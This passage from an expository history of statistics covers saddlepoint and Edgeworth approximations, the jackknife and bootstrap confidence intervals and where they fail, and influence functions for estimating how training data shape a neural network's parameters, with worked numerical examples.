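f(x) ≈ √(n/(2πK″(t))) × exp(n[K(t) − tx]), with K′(t) = x

The name "saddlepoint approximation" comes from the other derivation, which writes the density as an integral over complex numbers. The surface of the function being integrated is shaped like a saddle at the solution t.

The tilt also makes the error relative. The method approximates only at the centre of the tilted distribution, where the density is of ordinary size. The factor that undoes the tilt may be extremely small, but it scales the answer and the error in the same proportion, so an answer that was 1% too high stays 1% too high. The formula is a product of positive numbers, so it can't give a negative density.

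Lugannani and Rice (1980), in *Saddle Point Approximation for the Distribution of the Sum of Independent Random Variables*, show that for exponential data the saddlepoint density has the same percentage error at every point. This error equals that of Stirling's approximation to n!, which is 0.8% for ten observations. Rescaling the density to integrate to 1 therefore makes it exact. According to *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean*, rescaling gives the exact density only for normal, gamma and inverse normal data, but for a wide class of distributions the relative error has a bound proportional to 1/n that holds even far into the tails. The chapter compares the saddlepoint method to using a low-order Taylor expansion at many points, and Edgeworth's series to using a high-order expansion at one point.

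### The probability in a tail

Daniels's formula gives a density, so finding a tail probability from it requires integration. Robert Lugannani and Stephen Rice, who needed such probabilities for work on signal detection, found a formula that uses the solution t only at the boundary of the tail:

P(X̄ > x) ≈ 1 − Φ(w) + φ(w) × (1/u − 1/w)

w = √(2n[tx − K(t)]), with the same sign as t

u = t√(nK″(t))

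For x = 2, t is again 1/2, K(t) is 0.6931 and K″(t) is 4. Then w = √(20 × 0.3069) = 2.477 and u = 0.5 × √40 = 3.162. The normal tail beyond w is 0.006619, φ(w) is 0.01855 and 1/u − 1/w is −0.0874. The answer is

0.006619 − 0.001622 = 0.004997

which is about 0.04% above the exact value. For x = 0.2, t is −4, w is −4.024 and u is −2.530. Subtracting the formula's answer from 1 gives the lower tail as 0.0000465, which is within 0.1% of the exact value.

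| Average of ten unit exponentials | Above 1.2 | Above 2 | Below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2424 | 0.0050 | 0.0000465 |
| Normal | 0.2635 | 0.0008 | 0.0057 |
| Edgeworth, one term | 0.2429 | 0.0033 | −0.0036 |
| Edgeworth with 1/n terms | 0.2423 | 0.0055 | −0.0019 |
| Lugannani–Rice | 0.2424 | 0.0050 | 0.0000465 |

At the mean, t, w and u are all zero, so the formula would divide by zero. Lugannani and Rice show that its limit at that point agrees with Edgeworth's series. For ten exponentials, the limit gives a probability of 0.458 that the average exceeds 1, which matches the exact value to three decimal places.

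An exponential example is an easy test for the saddlepoint method, because tilting an exponential distribution produces another exponential. *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* also tests the method on averages of five observations from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The tail formula is within about 2.5% at every point tested, including one where the probability is 8 in a million. Edgeworth's series can be wrong by 20% in the same example.

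The chapter then considers the extreme case of a single observation, where averaging cannot improve the approximation. For a density with three peaks, the error in the tail probability reaches about 30%. For an asymmetric density with a very short upper tail, the formula gives more than double or less than half the true probability at the furthest point. The accuracy depends on how close the tilted distribution is to normal, and with one observation it may be far from normal.

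### What the calculations require

The one-term Edgeworth expansion needs only the mean, variance and skewness, all of which a researcher can estimate from a sample. A single formula then covers every value of z. (The skewness estimate can be poor in small samples, because it depends heavily on the few largest observations.)

The saddlepoint method needs the whole function K(t) and requires solving K′(t) = x again for each tail point x. For the exponential distribution the solution is t = 1 − 1/x, but most problems require a numerical search. Drawing a whole curve can avoid this search by choosing values of t and calculating x = K′(t) for each.

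The larger obstacle is often that K is infinite away from zero or that K′(t) = x has no solution. For Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the first four cumulants are finite, so Edgeworth's correction is available. But the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every t except zero, so the distribution can't be tilted. Lugannani and Rice also describe distributions for which K exists but K′(t) = x has a solution only for x up to some limit.

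In other problems K exists, but nobody has a usable formula for it or for the solution t. *On the approximation of saddlepoint expansions in statistics* says that this often hinders applications in econometrics, and gives conditions under which an approximate solution for t is good enough. Researchers can also estimate K by averaging exp(tx) over the observations in a sample. Tilting then reweights the observations, so the tilted mean can't exceed the largest one. The estimate is therefore of little use in the far tail, where the saddlepoint method has its greatest advantage.

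### How curvature enters

So far these corrections have dealt with the shape of the distribution of an average. If the quantity of interest is a curved function g of that average, the curvature changes the shape again. Edgeworth's approach can account for this through the cumulants of g(X̄). The second-order delta method already supplies the mean, g(μ) + g″σ²/(2n), and to leading order the variance is still g′²σ²/n. The same Taylor expansion gives

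third cumulant ≈ (g′³κ₃ + 3g′²g″σ⁴)/n²

with the derivatives evaluated at μ. The third cumulant contains one term from the skewness of the data and another from the curvature of g, so a curved function of perfectly normal data is skewed. Putting these cumulants into the expansion, for a g with positive slope, gives

P(√n[g(X̄) − g(μ)]/(g′σ) ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) − φ(z)/√n × [λ₃(z² − 1)/6 + cz²/2], where c = g″σ/g′

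Statisticians had used such expansions before they had a general proof that putting approximate cumulants into the series was legitimate. David Wallace conjectured in 1958 that it was. Bhattacharya and Ghosh (1978), in *On the Validity of the Formal Edgeworth Expansion*, proved it for sufficiently smooth functions of averages, which include sample variances, correlations and, under further conditions, maximum likelihood estimates. Skovgaard, in *Transformation of an Edgeworth Expansion by a Sequence of Smooth Functions*, extended the result to data that need not be identically distributed. He describes the calculation as the delta method with a longer Taylor series. (Researchers have since also carried cumulants through the layers of a neural network.)

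For the exponential function, this correction is accurate when the standard error is small but fails when it is large. Let T be normal with mean 0 and standard error s. The delta method puts 2.5% of the distribution of exp(T) below 1 − 1.96s. With s = 0.1, the true figure is 1.5% and the curvature correction gives 1.4%. With s = 1, the boundary is −0.96, and the true figure is zero because exp(T) is always positive, but the correction gives −8.7%. One extra term is not enough when the curvature is large over the range of the estimate.

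Curvature can also help by cancelling the skewness of the data. The average of ten unit exponentials has skewness 0.63. Its logarithm has skewness of about −0.32, which is smaller and in the opposite direction. For the cube root, c is −2/3 and the two terms in the third cumulant cancel exactly. Edwin Wilson and Margaret Hilferty recommended this transformation in 1931 for the chi-squared family, which includes this example after a change of scale. By the formulas above, the cube root of the average has mean 0.989 and standard deviation 0.105. The cube root of 2 is 1.260, or 2.57 standard deviations above that mean, and the normal tail beyond it is 0.0051. The exact probability is 0.0050, so an ordinary normal approximation on a better scale is nearly as accurate here as the saddlepoint formula. It is less accurate in the lower tail, where it gives 0.000063 and the exact value is 0.0000465.

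None of this fixes the delta method when the slope of g is zero, because the constant c has the slope in its denominator and Skovgaard's theorem excludes that case. If the denominator of a ratio may be near zero, the formulas still produce cumulants, but the ratio's true cumulants do not exist.

In practice σ is unknown too, and replacing it with an estimate σ̂ from the same sample reverses the direction of the skewness correction. Withers (1988), in *Nonparametric Confidence Intervals for Functions of Several Distributions*, gives the general formulas, which for an average become

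P(√n(X̄ − μ)/σ̂ ≤ z) ≈ Φ(z) + φ(z) × λ₃(2z² + 1)/(6√n)

The reversal happens because a sample of exponentials with a low average usually lacks large values, so its estimated standard deviation is also low. The average then appears to be more standard errors below μ than it really is.

The upper confidence limit X̄ + 1.645σ̂/√n is supposed to lie above the true mean in 95% of samples. For ten draws from an exponential distribution, the Edgeworth formula predicts coverage of about 88%, and for 1,000 draws about 94.3%, so a hundred times as much data reduces the error only tenfold. Statisticians call an interval first-order accurate if its one-sided coverage error shrinks like 1/√n, as here, and second-order accurate if it shrinks like 1/n. Withers obtains second-order accuracy by estimating the skewness term and moving the end of the interval to compensate. This requires working out first and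 second derivatives for each new statistic. Hall (1986) argued in *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* that the bootstrap can make the same correction by simulation instead.

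## The bootstrap and its limits, 1979 to 2019

A computer can measure an estimate's uncertainty without derivatives by changing the data slightly and recomputing the estimate. Statisticians had done so since the 1950s with the jackknife, which leaves out one observation at a time. In 1979 Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap, which draws a whole new sample from the old one.

### The jackknife and the bootstrap

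Let T be an estimate from n observations, T₋ᵢ the same estimate with observation i left out, and T̄ the average of the n values of T₋ᵢ. The jackknife estimate of the variance of T is

((n − 1)/n) × Σᵢ (T₋ᵢ − T̄)²

The jackknife multiplies the sum by a number close to 1, rather than dividing it by n as an ordinary variance would, because leaving out one observation changes the estimate much less than drawing a new sample would. For an average, the formula gives exactly the usual σ̂²/n, where σ̂ is the sample standard deviation.

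The bootstrap, as Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, set it out, works as follows:

1. Give each of the n observations a probability of 1/n, so that the sample stands in for the population.
2. Draw n observations at random with replacement. Some of the originals will appear more than once, and in a large sample about 37% will not appear at all.
3. Recompute the estimate on this resample. The result, T*, is one bootstrap replication.
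4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The replications scatter around T roughly as T scatters around the true value θ, so their standard deviation estimates the standard error. A parametric bootstrap draws the new data from a fitted model instead, such as a normal distribution with the sample's mean and variance. (Researchers have since resampled prompts in a similar way to test explanations of neural networks.)

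The bootstrap needs only a program that computes the estimate. One of Efron's examples was a linear classifier fitted to ten observations from each of two groups. Its error rate on those observations was, on average, 6.2 percentage points lower than its error rate on new ones. The bootstrap estimate of this gap averaged 5.7 points, with a standard deviation of 2.6 from one data set to the next. The estimate from cross-validation, which tests the classifier on each observation after refitting it without that observation, averaged 5.4 points but had a standard deviation of 7.8.

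### The jackknife as a linear approximation

A list of weights describes a resample completely. Let P*ᵢ be the fraction of the resample made up of copies of observation i. In the original sample every weight is 1/n. The estimate is a function of the weights, and if it has a slope Uᵢ with respect to each of them, then to first order

T* ≈ T + Σᵢ Uᵢ(P*ᵢ − 1/n)

The variances and covariances of the weights follow an exact formula, so the delta method gives T* a variance of Σᵢ Uᵢ²/n². Efron showed that the jackknife calculates essentially this sum. It approximates each slope Uᵢ by leaving out one observation and measuring the change, so it is a linear approximation to the bootstrap.

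Leaving out one observation also changes the weights much less than resampling does. The new weights are about 1/n away from the original ones when one observation is missing, but typically about 1/√n away for a resample, which is ten times as far with 100 observations. This difference hardly matters for an average or a correlation, whose slopes change little over such distances, but it matters for a median.

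In a sample with an even number of observations, the median is halfway between the two middle values. Leaving out one observation from the lower half makes the upper middle value the median, and leaving out one from the upper half makes the lower middle value the median. All n recomputed medians therefore equal one of two numbers, and the jackknife variance depends only on the gap between them.

That gap varies greatly from sample to sample. In large samples, the jackknife variance divided by the correct variance behaves like the square of a unit exponential variable, which has mean 2 and variance 20, and adding more data does not reduce this spread. The jackknife variance is less than a tenth of the correct variance in about 27% of samples and more than four times the correct variance in about 14%.

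A bootstrap resample can move the median further. With 13 observations, the median of a resample is the original median 22% of the time, one of the two neighbouring values 39% of the time, and a more distant value the remaining 39%. Efron showed that the bootstrap variance approaches the correct value as the sample grows. In 200 simulated samples of 13 normal observations, the bootstrap estimate of the median's typical error was about 6% too high on average, but it varied by about a third from sample to sample.

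### Twenty patients

Estimating a standard error is easier than finding a good confidence interval. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) illustrates the difference with data from 20 HIV-positive patients who received an experimental drug. Doctors measured each patient's CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, before treatment and a year later, and the correlation between the two measurements was 0.723.

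If the pairs of measurements follow a normal distribution, the exact 90% interval for the true correlation is 0.47 to 0.86. The delta method gives a standard error of (1 − 0.723²)/√20, or 0.107. Going 1.645 standard errors in each direction gives the standard interval, 0.55 to 0.90.

A 90% interval should leave a 5% chance of error at each end. If the true correlation were 0.55, the lower end of the standard interval, the probability of a sample correlation above the observed 0.723 would be 12%. If it were 0.90, the upper end, the probability of one below 0.723 would be only 1%. Both ends of the standard interval are therefore too high.

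DiCiccio and Efron then drew samples of 20 pairs from the fitted normal distribution and used them to construct a bootstrap interval called BCa. It ran from 0.47 to 0.86, the same as the exact interval to two decimal places. Fisher's artanh scale does almost as well, but Fisher had to discover it for this particular problem, while the BCa method uses the same procedure for any estimate.

### Percentile, percentile-t and BCa intervals

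The ten machine parts with exponentially distributed lifetimes are a convenient test for these intervals. Suppose their observed average lifetime is 1 year and the true mean θ is unknown. The gamma distribution gives an exact 90% interval for θ of 0.64 to 1.84 years. An exponential distribution's standard deviation equals its mean, so the estimated standard error is 1/√10 = 0.316 years and the standard 90% interval is 0.48 to 1.52 years.

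The simplest bootstrap interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the replications. Drawing sets of ten lifetimes from an exponential distribution with mean 1 gives 0.54 to 1.57, which is only slightly better than the standard interval. If θ were 1.84, the average of ten lifetimes would have a standard error of 0.58. But the replications all come from a distribution with mean 1, where the standard error of the average is 0.316, so they can't show how the standard error would change if θ were larger.

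The percentile-t interval, also called bootstrap-t, deals with this by dividing each error by its own estimated standard error. Each resample gives an estimate T* and a standard error s*, and from these

t* = (T* − T)/s*

If t*₀.₀₅ and t*₀.₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of t*, the interval runs from T − s t*₀.₉₅ to T − s t*₀.₀₅. The upper percentile determines the lower end because a large t* means an estimate was too high. For ten exponential lifetimes, the percentiles are −2.67 and 1.15, whereas the standard interval uses −1.645 and 1.645. The resulting interval, 0.64 to 1.84, is exact because (T − θ)/s is pivotal, meaning that its distribution is the same whatever θ is.

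BCa stands for "bias-corrected and accelerated". This method goes back to the percentiles of T* but chooses different ones. For a limit that should have probability α below it, it takes the percentile of the replications at

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z_α)/(1 − a(z₀ + z_α)) )

Here z_α is the standard normal quantile for α, such as 1.645 for 95%. The bias correction z₀ is the standard normal quantile for the fraction of replications that fall below T. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the parameter changes. If both constants are zero, the formula returns α and the result is the percentile interval.

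For the ten lifetimes, 54.2% of replications are below 1, which gives z₀ = 0.106, and DiCiccio and Efron calculate a as 0.105. At the upper end, z₀ + z_α is 1.751. Dividing this by 1 − 0.105 × 1.751 gives 2.146, and adding z₀ gives 2.252, which corresponds to the 98.8th percentile. The same steps at the lower end give the 11.1th percentile. The replications at these two percentiles give an interval of 0.64 to 1.84, which agrees with the exact interval.

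| 90% interval | Ten lifetimes, average 1 | 20 patients, correlation 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.64 to 1.84 | 0.47 to 0.86 |
| Standard | 0.48 to 1.52 | 0.55 to 0.90 |
| Percentile | 0.54 to 1.57 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| Percentile-t | 0.64 to 1.84 | 0.45 to 0.87 |
| BCa | 0.64 to 1.84 | 0.47 to 0.86 |

(The percentile limits for the patients come from Fisher's approximation to the distribution of a correlation.) The percentile interval does fairly well for the correlation because the estimate is nearly normal on Fisher's scale, with a nearly constant standard error. No such scale exists for the average lifetime. Taking logarithms makes its standard error constant, but the logarithm is still skewed.

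The BCa formula comes from a weaker assumption. It requires some increasing function of the estimate to be normal, but allows this function to have a bias of z₀ standard errors and a standard error that changes linearly at rate a. Nobody needs to know what the function is. When there is no model for the data, the acceleration comes from the slopes that the jackknife approximates:

a ≈ (1/6) × Σᵢ Uᵢ³ / (Σᵢ Uᵢ²)^(3/2)

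For an average, this is one sixth of the sample's skewness divided by √n.

Percentile-t intervals depend on the scale of the parameter, and DiCiccio and Efron warn that they can become very long when the standard errors are unstable, especially without a model. BCa intervals don't depend on the scale and tend to stay closer to the standard interval. When DiCiccio and Efron resampled the 20 patients directly, without assuming normality, BCa gave 0.55 to 0.85 and percentile-t gave 0.51 to 0.86. There is no exact interval to compare these with, and DiCiccio and Efron say the bootstrap's advantage in small samples has been less striking in such problems.

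### Why percentile-t and BCa gain an order of accuracy

Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, compared seven bootstrap methods and found percentile-t and BCa the most promising. Both are second-order accurate, while the standard and percentile intervals are only first-order accurate. Hall also found serious coverage errors in some of the other methods.

Horowitz (2018), in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, explains the improvement by comparing two Edgeworth expansions, one for the true distribution of a statistic and one for its bootstrap distribution, which uses the sample's cumulants in place of the population's. For (T − θ)/s, both expansions begin with the standard normal distribution, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The next terms are of order 1/√n and contain the skewness. The sample's skewness differs from the population's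 by about 1/√n, so the difference between these terms is of order 1/n.

If T − θ is not divided by s, the first terms don't cancel. The true distribution depends on the unknown standard deviation, while the bootstrap distribution depends on its estimate, which has a relative error of about 1/√n. The bootstrap's error is therefore of the same order as that of a normal approximation.

The formulas for an average show how much of the correction a percentile interval misses. The second-order correct upper limit is

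X̄ + (σ̂/√n) × [z + λ₃(2z² + 1)/(6√n)]

where λ₃ is the skewness of one observation and z is the normal value for the chosen confidence level. The percentile method gives, to the same order,

X̄ + (σ̂/√n) × [z + λ₃(z² − 1)/(6√n)]

At z = 1.645, 2z² + 1 is 6.4 and z² − 1 is 1.7, so the percentile method makes only about a quarter of the necessary correction. In the lifetimes example, the method moved the upper limit from 1.52 to 1.57, but the exact limit was 1.84.

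Errors from skewness largely cancel in a confidence interval that extends equally far on each side of the estimate. According to Horowitz, the interval's coverage error shrinks like 1/n with normal cutoffs and like 1/n² with percentile-t cutoffs. Hall also showed in 1986 that resampling from the resamples, a procedure called the iterated bootstrap, can remove further terms of the error.

### The cost of resampling

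Estimating a standard error takes about 200 bootstrap replications. DiCiccio and Efron recommend about 2,000 for BCa limits, which they estimate takes roughly 1,000 times as much computation as a standard interval. BCa limits need more replications because they depend on the tails of the distribution, and the 5th percentile of 200 replications depends on only the ten lowest values.

The bootstrap was already affordable for small problems in 1979. Efron reported that 100 replications of the classifier analysis, with 20 points in each group, took 0.15 seconds on Stanford's computer and cost about 40 cents. But the total computing time grows in proportion to the time needed to compute the estimate once. Percentile-t also needs a standard error for every resample. Without a formula for it, computing it numerically multiplies the work by at least p + 1, where p is the number of parameters in the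 model.

More accurate intervals take even more computation. A method called calibration uses the bootstrap to estimate an interval's true coverage, then adjusts the stated level to compensate. This requires repeating the whole interval calculation another thousand or so times. For BCa, that would mean computing the original estimate about a million times.

For smooth estimates, second derivatives can replace most of these replications. DiCiccio and Efron's ABC method ("approximate bootstrap confidence intervals") estimates the BCa limits from derivatives near the original data. They tested it on the exam scores of 22 students, estimating the variance of the scores in the direction in which they varied most. BCa gave an interval of 379 to 1,164 after about 2,200 replications, and ABC gave 379 to 1,172 after 46 recomputations.

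### Where resampling fails

Suppose X₁ to Xₙ are drawn uniformly from the range 0 to θ, and the largest observation is used to estimate θ. This estimate is always a little too low. A bootstrap resample contains the largest observation with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 63% as n grows. In large samples, about 63% of the replications therefore equal the estimate exactly, whereas the estimate never equals θ. No replication can exceed the largest observation, so a percentile interval falls below θ in every sample.

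Here the failure comes from resampling the data. A parametric bootstrap that draws from the whole range between 0 and the largest observation reproduces the error correctly, because the ratio of the new maximum to the old one has the same distribution as the ratio of the old one to θ. In other problems the parametric bootstrap fails too.

Suppose we want to estimate |μ|, the absolute value of a mean, when μ is 0. The absolute value function has a kink at 0, where its slope changes from −1 to 1. Measured in standard errors of X̄, the error of the estimate |X̄| is never negative and averages 0.80. The bootstrap approximates the distribution of this error with that of |X̄*| − |X̄|, where X̄* is the average of a resample. If the sample average is one standard error above 0, the resampled averages are centred on 1, so this difference can be as low as −1 and averages only 0.17. If the sample average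 is two standard errors above 0, the difference averages 0.02.

The bootstrap measures how the function varies around the estimate, but the actual error depends on how it varies around the true value. If the function is nearly straight across both, the same slope applies in both places and the bootstrap gives the right answer. Nobody has to calculate the slope, because resampling measures differences in the function directly. At a kink, the two places have different slopes. More data brings the estimate closer to the kink, but the standard error shrinks just as fast, so the estimate is still typically about one standard error away.

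Fang and Santos (2019), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved that this is a general rule for functions with a directional derivative, meaning a well-defined rate of change in each direction, as |μ| has at 0. If the underlying estimate is approximately normal in large samples and the bootstrap works for it, then the bootstrap also works for a function of that estimate if and only if the function has a full derivative at the true value, meaning that a single linear function describes the change in every direction. The ordinary bootstrap therefore fails if the limiting distribution of the resulting estimate isn't normal.

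The median meets this condition even though the jackknife fails for it, because the theorem concerns the derivative at the true distribution. The population median changes smoothly if the density at the median is positive, while the sample median jumps from one observation to another as the weights change.

Parameters on a boundary lead to the same problem. If a mean is known to be at least 0, the natural estimate is X̄ when X̄ is positive and 0 otherwise, a function with a kink at 0. When the true mean is 0, the estimate is 0 in half of all samples. But if a sample's average is one standard error above 0, only 16% of its bootstrap replications are 0. *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary* (Andrews, 2000) used this example to show that the bootstrap is inconsistent here, meaning its distribution doesn't approach the correct one however large the sample. Economists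 encounter such boundaries when a theory gives only inequalities, because they don't know which ones hold as equalities.

Another example in Fang and Santos is the larger of two means. If the means are equal, the derivative depends on which estimate moves up, so the bootstrap fails. If they differ, the bootstrap works in large samples, but the sample may need to be very large when the difference is small.

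A smooth function can also cause trouble if its slope is zero. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, studied cases such as μ² at μ = 0, where the limit of nX̄² is σ² times a chi-squared variable. The bootstrap version is

n(X̄*² − X̄²) = n(X̄* − X̄)² + 2nX̄(X̄* − X̄)

The first term on the right has the correct distribution. The second should be zero, because the slope at the true mean is zero, but the bootstrap uses the slope at X̄, which is 2X̄. Both terms stay the same size as n grows. (Fang and Santos's theorem still holds, but on its √n scale the true and bootstrap distributions both shrink to zero, so they are useless for an interval.) Chen and Fang proved that the bootstrap fails this way whenever the slope is zero and the second-order term isn't.

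When μ is 0, the delta method's interval for μ² almost always covers the true value, but a percentile interval never does if the data are continuous. The squares of the resampled averages are all positive, so the interval's lower end is positive too. The percentile interval for |μ| fails in the same way.

### Weak instruments

Economists often estimate the effect of a treatment with an instrument, something that changes who receives the treatment but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, a lottery might give some people a place on a training course. To estimate the effect of the course on earnings, a researcher can divide the difference in earnings between winners and losers by the difference in their attendance. If the lottery hardly changes attendance, it is a weak instrument and the denominator is close to zero.

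In 1997 Douglas Staiger and James Stock analysed this situation by letting the instrument become weaker as the sample grew, so that its effect on the treatment stayed a fixed number of standard errors from zero. The distribution of the estimated treatment effect then did not become normal, even in the limit. If the instrument is weak enough, the normal approximation can therefore be poor even in a sample of many thousands of people. The same year Jean-Marie Dufour proved that confidence sets in such models must sometimes be unbounded to have correct coverage, as Gleser and Hwang had shown for ratios.

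The bootstrap has the same difficulty here as at a kink. If the true denominator is zero, the estimated one is typically about a standard error away from zero, and every resample is drawn from a population in which the instrument's effect equals that estimate. The replications therefore show how the ratio would vary with a stronger instrument than the actual one.

A percentile interval also has finite limits. For the earlier ratio of 4 to 1.5, with standard errors of 1, the 95% percentile interval runs from about −17 to 24. It includes zero, as the delta-method interval does, and excludes the ratios above 24 that Fieller's set keeps. By Dufour's theorem, no resampling method can solve the problem if its limits are always finite.

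### Smaller resamples, subsampling and inverted tests

One remedy for a kink is to draw fewer observations in each resample. The "m out of n" bootstrap draws m observations with replacement, where m is much smaller than n. Suppose n is 10,000, m is 100 and the sample average is one standard error from the kink at 0. An average of 100 observations has a standard error ten times as large, so the sample average is only 0.1 of these larger standard errors from the kink. The bootstrap figure for the average error of |X̄| rises from 0.17 to 0.70, much closer to the correct 0.80. The chance that the largest of the 10,000 observations appears in a resample falls from 63% to 1%.

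Subsampling draws the m observations without replacement. Horowitz points out that each subsample is a random sample of size m from the population, whereas an ordinary bootstrap resample is a random sample only from the observed data. The method works under very weak conditions if m grows with n while m/n goes to zero. But the researcher has to choose m, and has to know how quickly the estimate's error shrinks as the sample grows in order to rescale the results from size m to size n.

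Smaller samples also reduce accuracy. Horowitz puts the ordinary bootstrap's error in estimating a distribution at 1/√n or less in most problems where it works, compared with about 1/n^(1/3) for subsampling. Chen and Fang add that tests based on either method can be invalid when the function has a kink, because an approximation that is good at each fixed value may still be poor for true values near the kink.

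Fang and Santos propose keeping full-size resamples and estimating the directional derivative separately. For the larger of two means, the researcher checks whether the sample averages differ by more than a chosen threshold. If they do, the researcher uses only the resampled errors of the larger average. Otherwise, the researcher takes the larger of the two resampled errors in each resample. The threshold must shrink as the sample grows, but more slowly than 1/√n, so that chance differences between equal means rarely exceed it.

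For a smooth function with zero slope, Chen and Fang extend Gutti Jogesh Babu's 1984 correction, which subtracts the linear term from each replication. For μ² this leaves n(X̄* − X̄)², which has the correct chi-squared limit. The researcher has to calculate a derivative again, and the method doesn't work if the function also has a kink. Squaring an interval for μ, as before, is simpler for μ², and the same approach works for |μ|.

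The remedy for a weak instrument is to test each possible value of the treatment effect and keep those that the test doesn't reject. This is called inverting a test. In the lottery example, a researcher tests an effect of £2,000 by subtracting £2,000 from the earnings of everyone who took the course, then comparing winners with losers. If £2,000 is the true effect, the lottery should make no difference to what remains. Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proposed a test of this kind in 1949.

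The calculation never divides by the difference in attendance. When the lottery hardly affects attendance, the test may reject no value, and the confidence set is then unbounded, as Dufour's theorem requires. Fieller's method for ratios uses the same idea. The bootstrap is still useful for finding the cutoff for each test, because in large samples the distribution of the test statistic doesn't depend on the strength of the instrument.

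## Changing a network's training data, 1996 to 2026

Training a neural network is also a form of estimation. The numbers it adjusts, called parameters, are estimates computed from a sample of data, and a different sample would have led to different predictions. To bootstrap a prediction, a researcher has to retrain the network on every resample. The computation this required made linear approximations attractive in the 1990s, first for standard errors and later for estimating what a network would have learned without particular training examples.

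### Standard errors for small networks

A network's prediction for a given input is a function of its parameters, so the delta method applies. Let g be the vector of slopes of the prediction with respect to the parameters, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training error at its minimum. If the training error is half the sum of squared residuals and the noise in the data has the same variance σ² everywhere, then

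Var(prediction) ≈ σ² gᵀH⁻¹g

which Dybowski and Roberts (2001), in *Confidence Intervals and Prediction Intervals for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, use to put intervals around predictions. H describes how steeply the error rises as the parameters move away from the minimum. Where the error rises slowly, the data leave the parameters poorly determined, and H⁻¹ makes the variance large.

Tibshirani (1996), in *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, compared this formula with bootstrap methods and with the "sandwich" estimator. The sandwich estimator replaces σ²H⁻¹ with

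H⁻¹(Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ∇ℓᵢᵀ)H⁻¹

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the error on training example i. It measures the noise from these gradients, so it doesn't need the variance to be the same everywhere.

The bootstrap methods performed best across Tibshirani's examples, partly because they captured the variation caused by random starting weights. A network's training error can have many local minima, and training from a different start may end in a different one. The delta method and the sandwich estimator use slopes and curvature at a single minimum, so they miss this variation. A bootstrap that retrains from a new start each time includes both this variation and sampling variation.

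One way to resample is to draw whole pairs of inputs and outputs. The other is to keep the inputs fixed and add resampled residuals to the fitted outputs, which assumes that the noise doesn't depend on the input. Dybowski and Roberts say that 25 to 200 replications are typical and warn that this could take a lot of computation for a large network. They also point out that the delta method can fail when software tries to invert H. In *Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, training stops when the error begins to rise on the 37% or so of examples that each resample leaves out.

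In 2017 Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell trained small groups of networks from different starts on the same full data set and found that the spread of their predictions was a good guide to uncertainty. Every network in such a "deep ensemble" sees the same data, so the spread reflects the randomness of training and, unlike a bootstrap standard error, leaves out the variation from one sample to another.

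### From data weights to the influence function

Suppose that training example i has a weight wᵢ and that training finds the parameters θ̂ that minimise Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ(θ), where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. Ordinary training sets every weight to 1, and removing an example sets its weight to 0. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

Σᵢ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0

If wⱼ changes, θ̂ has to move to keep the sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to wⱼ gives

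∇ℓⱼ(θ̂) + H ∂θ̂/∂wⱼ = 0

and therefore ∂θ̂/∂wⱼ = −H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ(θ̂). Removing the example is a step of −1 in its weight, so to first order the parameters change by H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ. Let f be some measurement of the trained network, such as its loss on a test example. By the chain rule,

f(without j) − f(with j) ≈ ∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓⱼ

Frank Hampel introduced the influence function in robust statistics in 1974. It estimates the effect of removing a group of data points by adding up the estimated effects of removing each one.

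The influence function is the delta method with the data weights as inputs. Efron's analysis of the jackknife used the same slopes, and the delta method turns them into a variance by adding up their squares:

Σⱼ (∇fᵀH⁻¹∇ℓⱼ)² = ∇fᵀH⁻¹(Σⱼ ∇ℓⱼ∇ℓⱼᵀ)H⁻¹∇f

If f is a prediction, ∇f is the vector g and the right-hand side is the sandwich estimate of the prediction's variance. Statisticians call this calculation the infinitesimal jackknife because it changes each observation's weight infinitesimally instead of leaving the whole observation out. Researchers who study training data use the same slopes, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to each observation's weight, but one at a time.

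For an average, the error in the approximation can be calculated exactly. The average x̄ of n observations minimises the sum of ½(θ − xᵢ)², so H is n and ∇ℓⱼ is x̄ − xⱼ. The influence function estimates that removing xⱼ changes the average by (x̄ − xⱼ)/n, and the true change is (x̄ − xⱼ)/(n − 1). With 100 observations, the estimate is only 1% too small. If we instead remove 20 observations that average 1 above x̄, the estimated change is −20/100, or −0.20, and the true change is −20/80, or −0.25. The estimate is now 20% too small because the formula keeps H at 100 when only 80 observations remain.

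### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats θ̂ as a single well-defined function of the weights on the training examples. But a network's loss has many minima, and removing an example could lead training to a different one.

It also requires the gradient to be exactly zero at the end of training. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* notes that training a network to its exact optimum can be difficult and may cause overfitting, so in practice researchers stop earlier.

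H must also have an inverse. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loss surfaces of networks are often flat or curve downwards in some directions. If the surface is flat in a direction, H⁻¹ does not exist, and if it curves downwards, H⁻¹ does not describe a minimum. The usual remedy is to replace H with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and to add a small constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction.

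Damping changes what the formula estimates, sometimes for the better. Suppose the loss is quadratic and removing an example shifts the gradient by 1 in a direction where the curvature is h. The new minimum is then 1/h away from the old one. Starting from the old minimum, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves a distance of (1 − (1 − 0.1h)¹⁰⁰)/h in 100 steps.

| Curvature h | Distance to new minimum | Distance covered in 100 steps | Estimate with damping of 0.1 |
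|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 |

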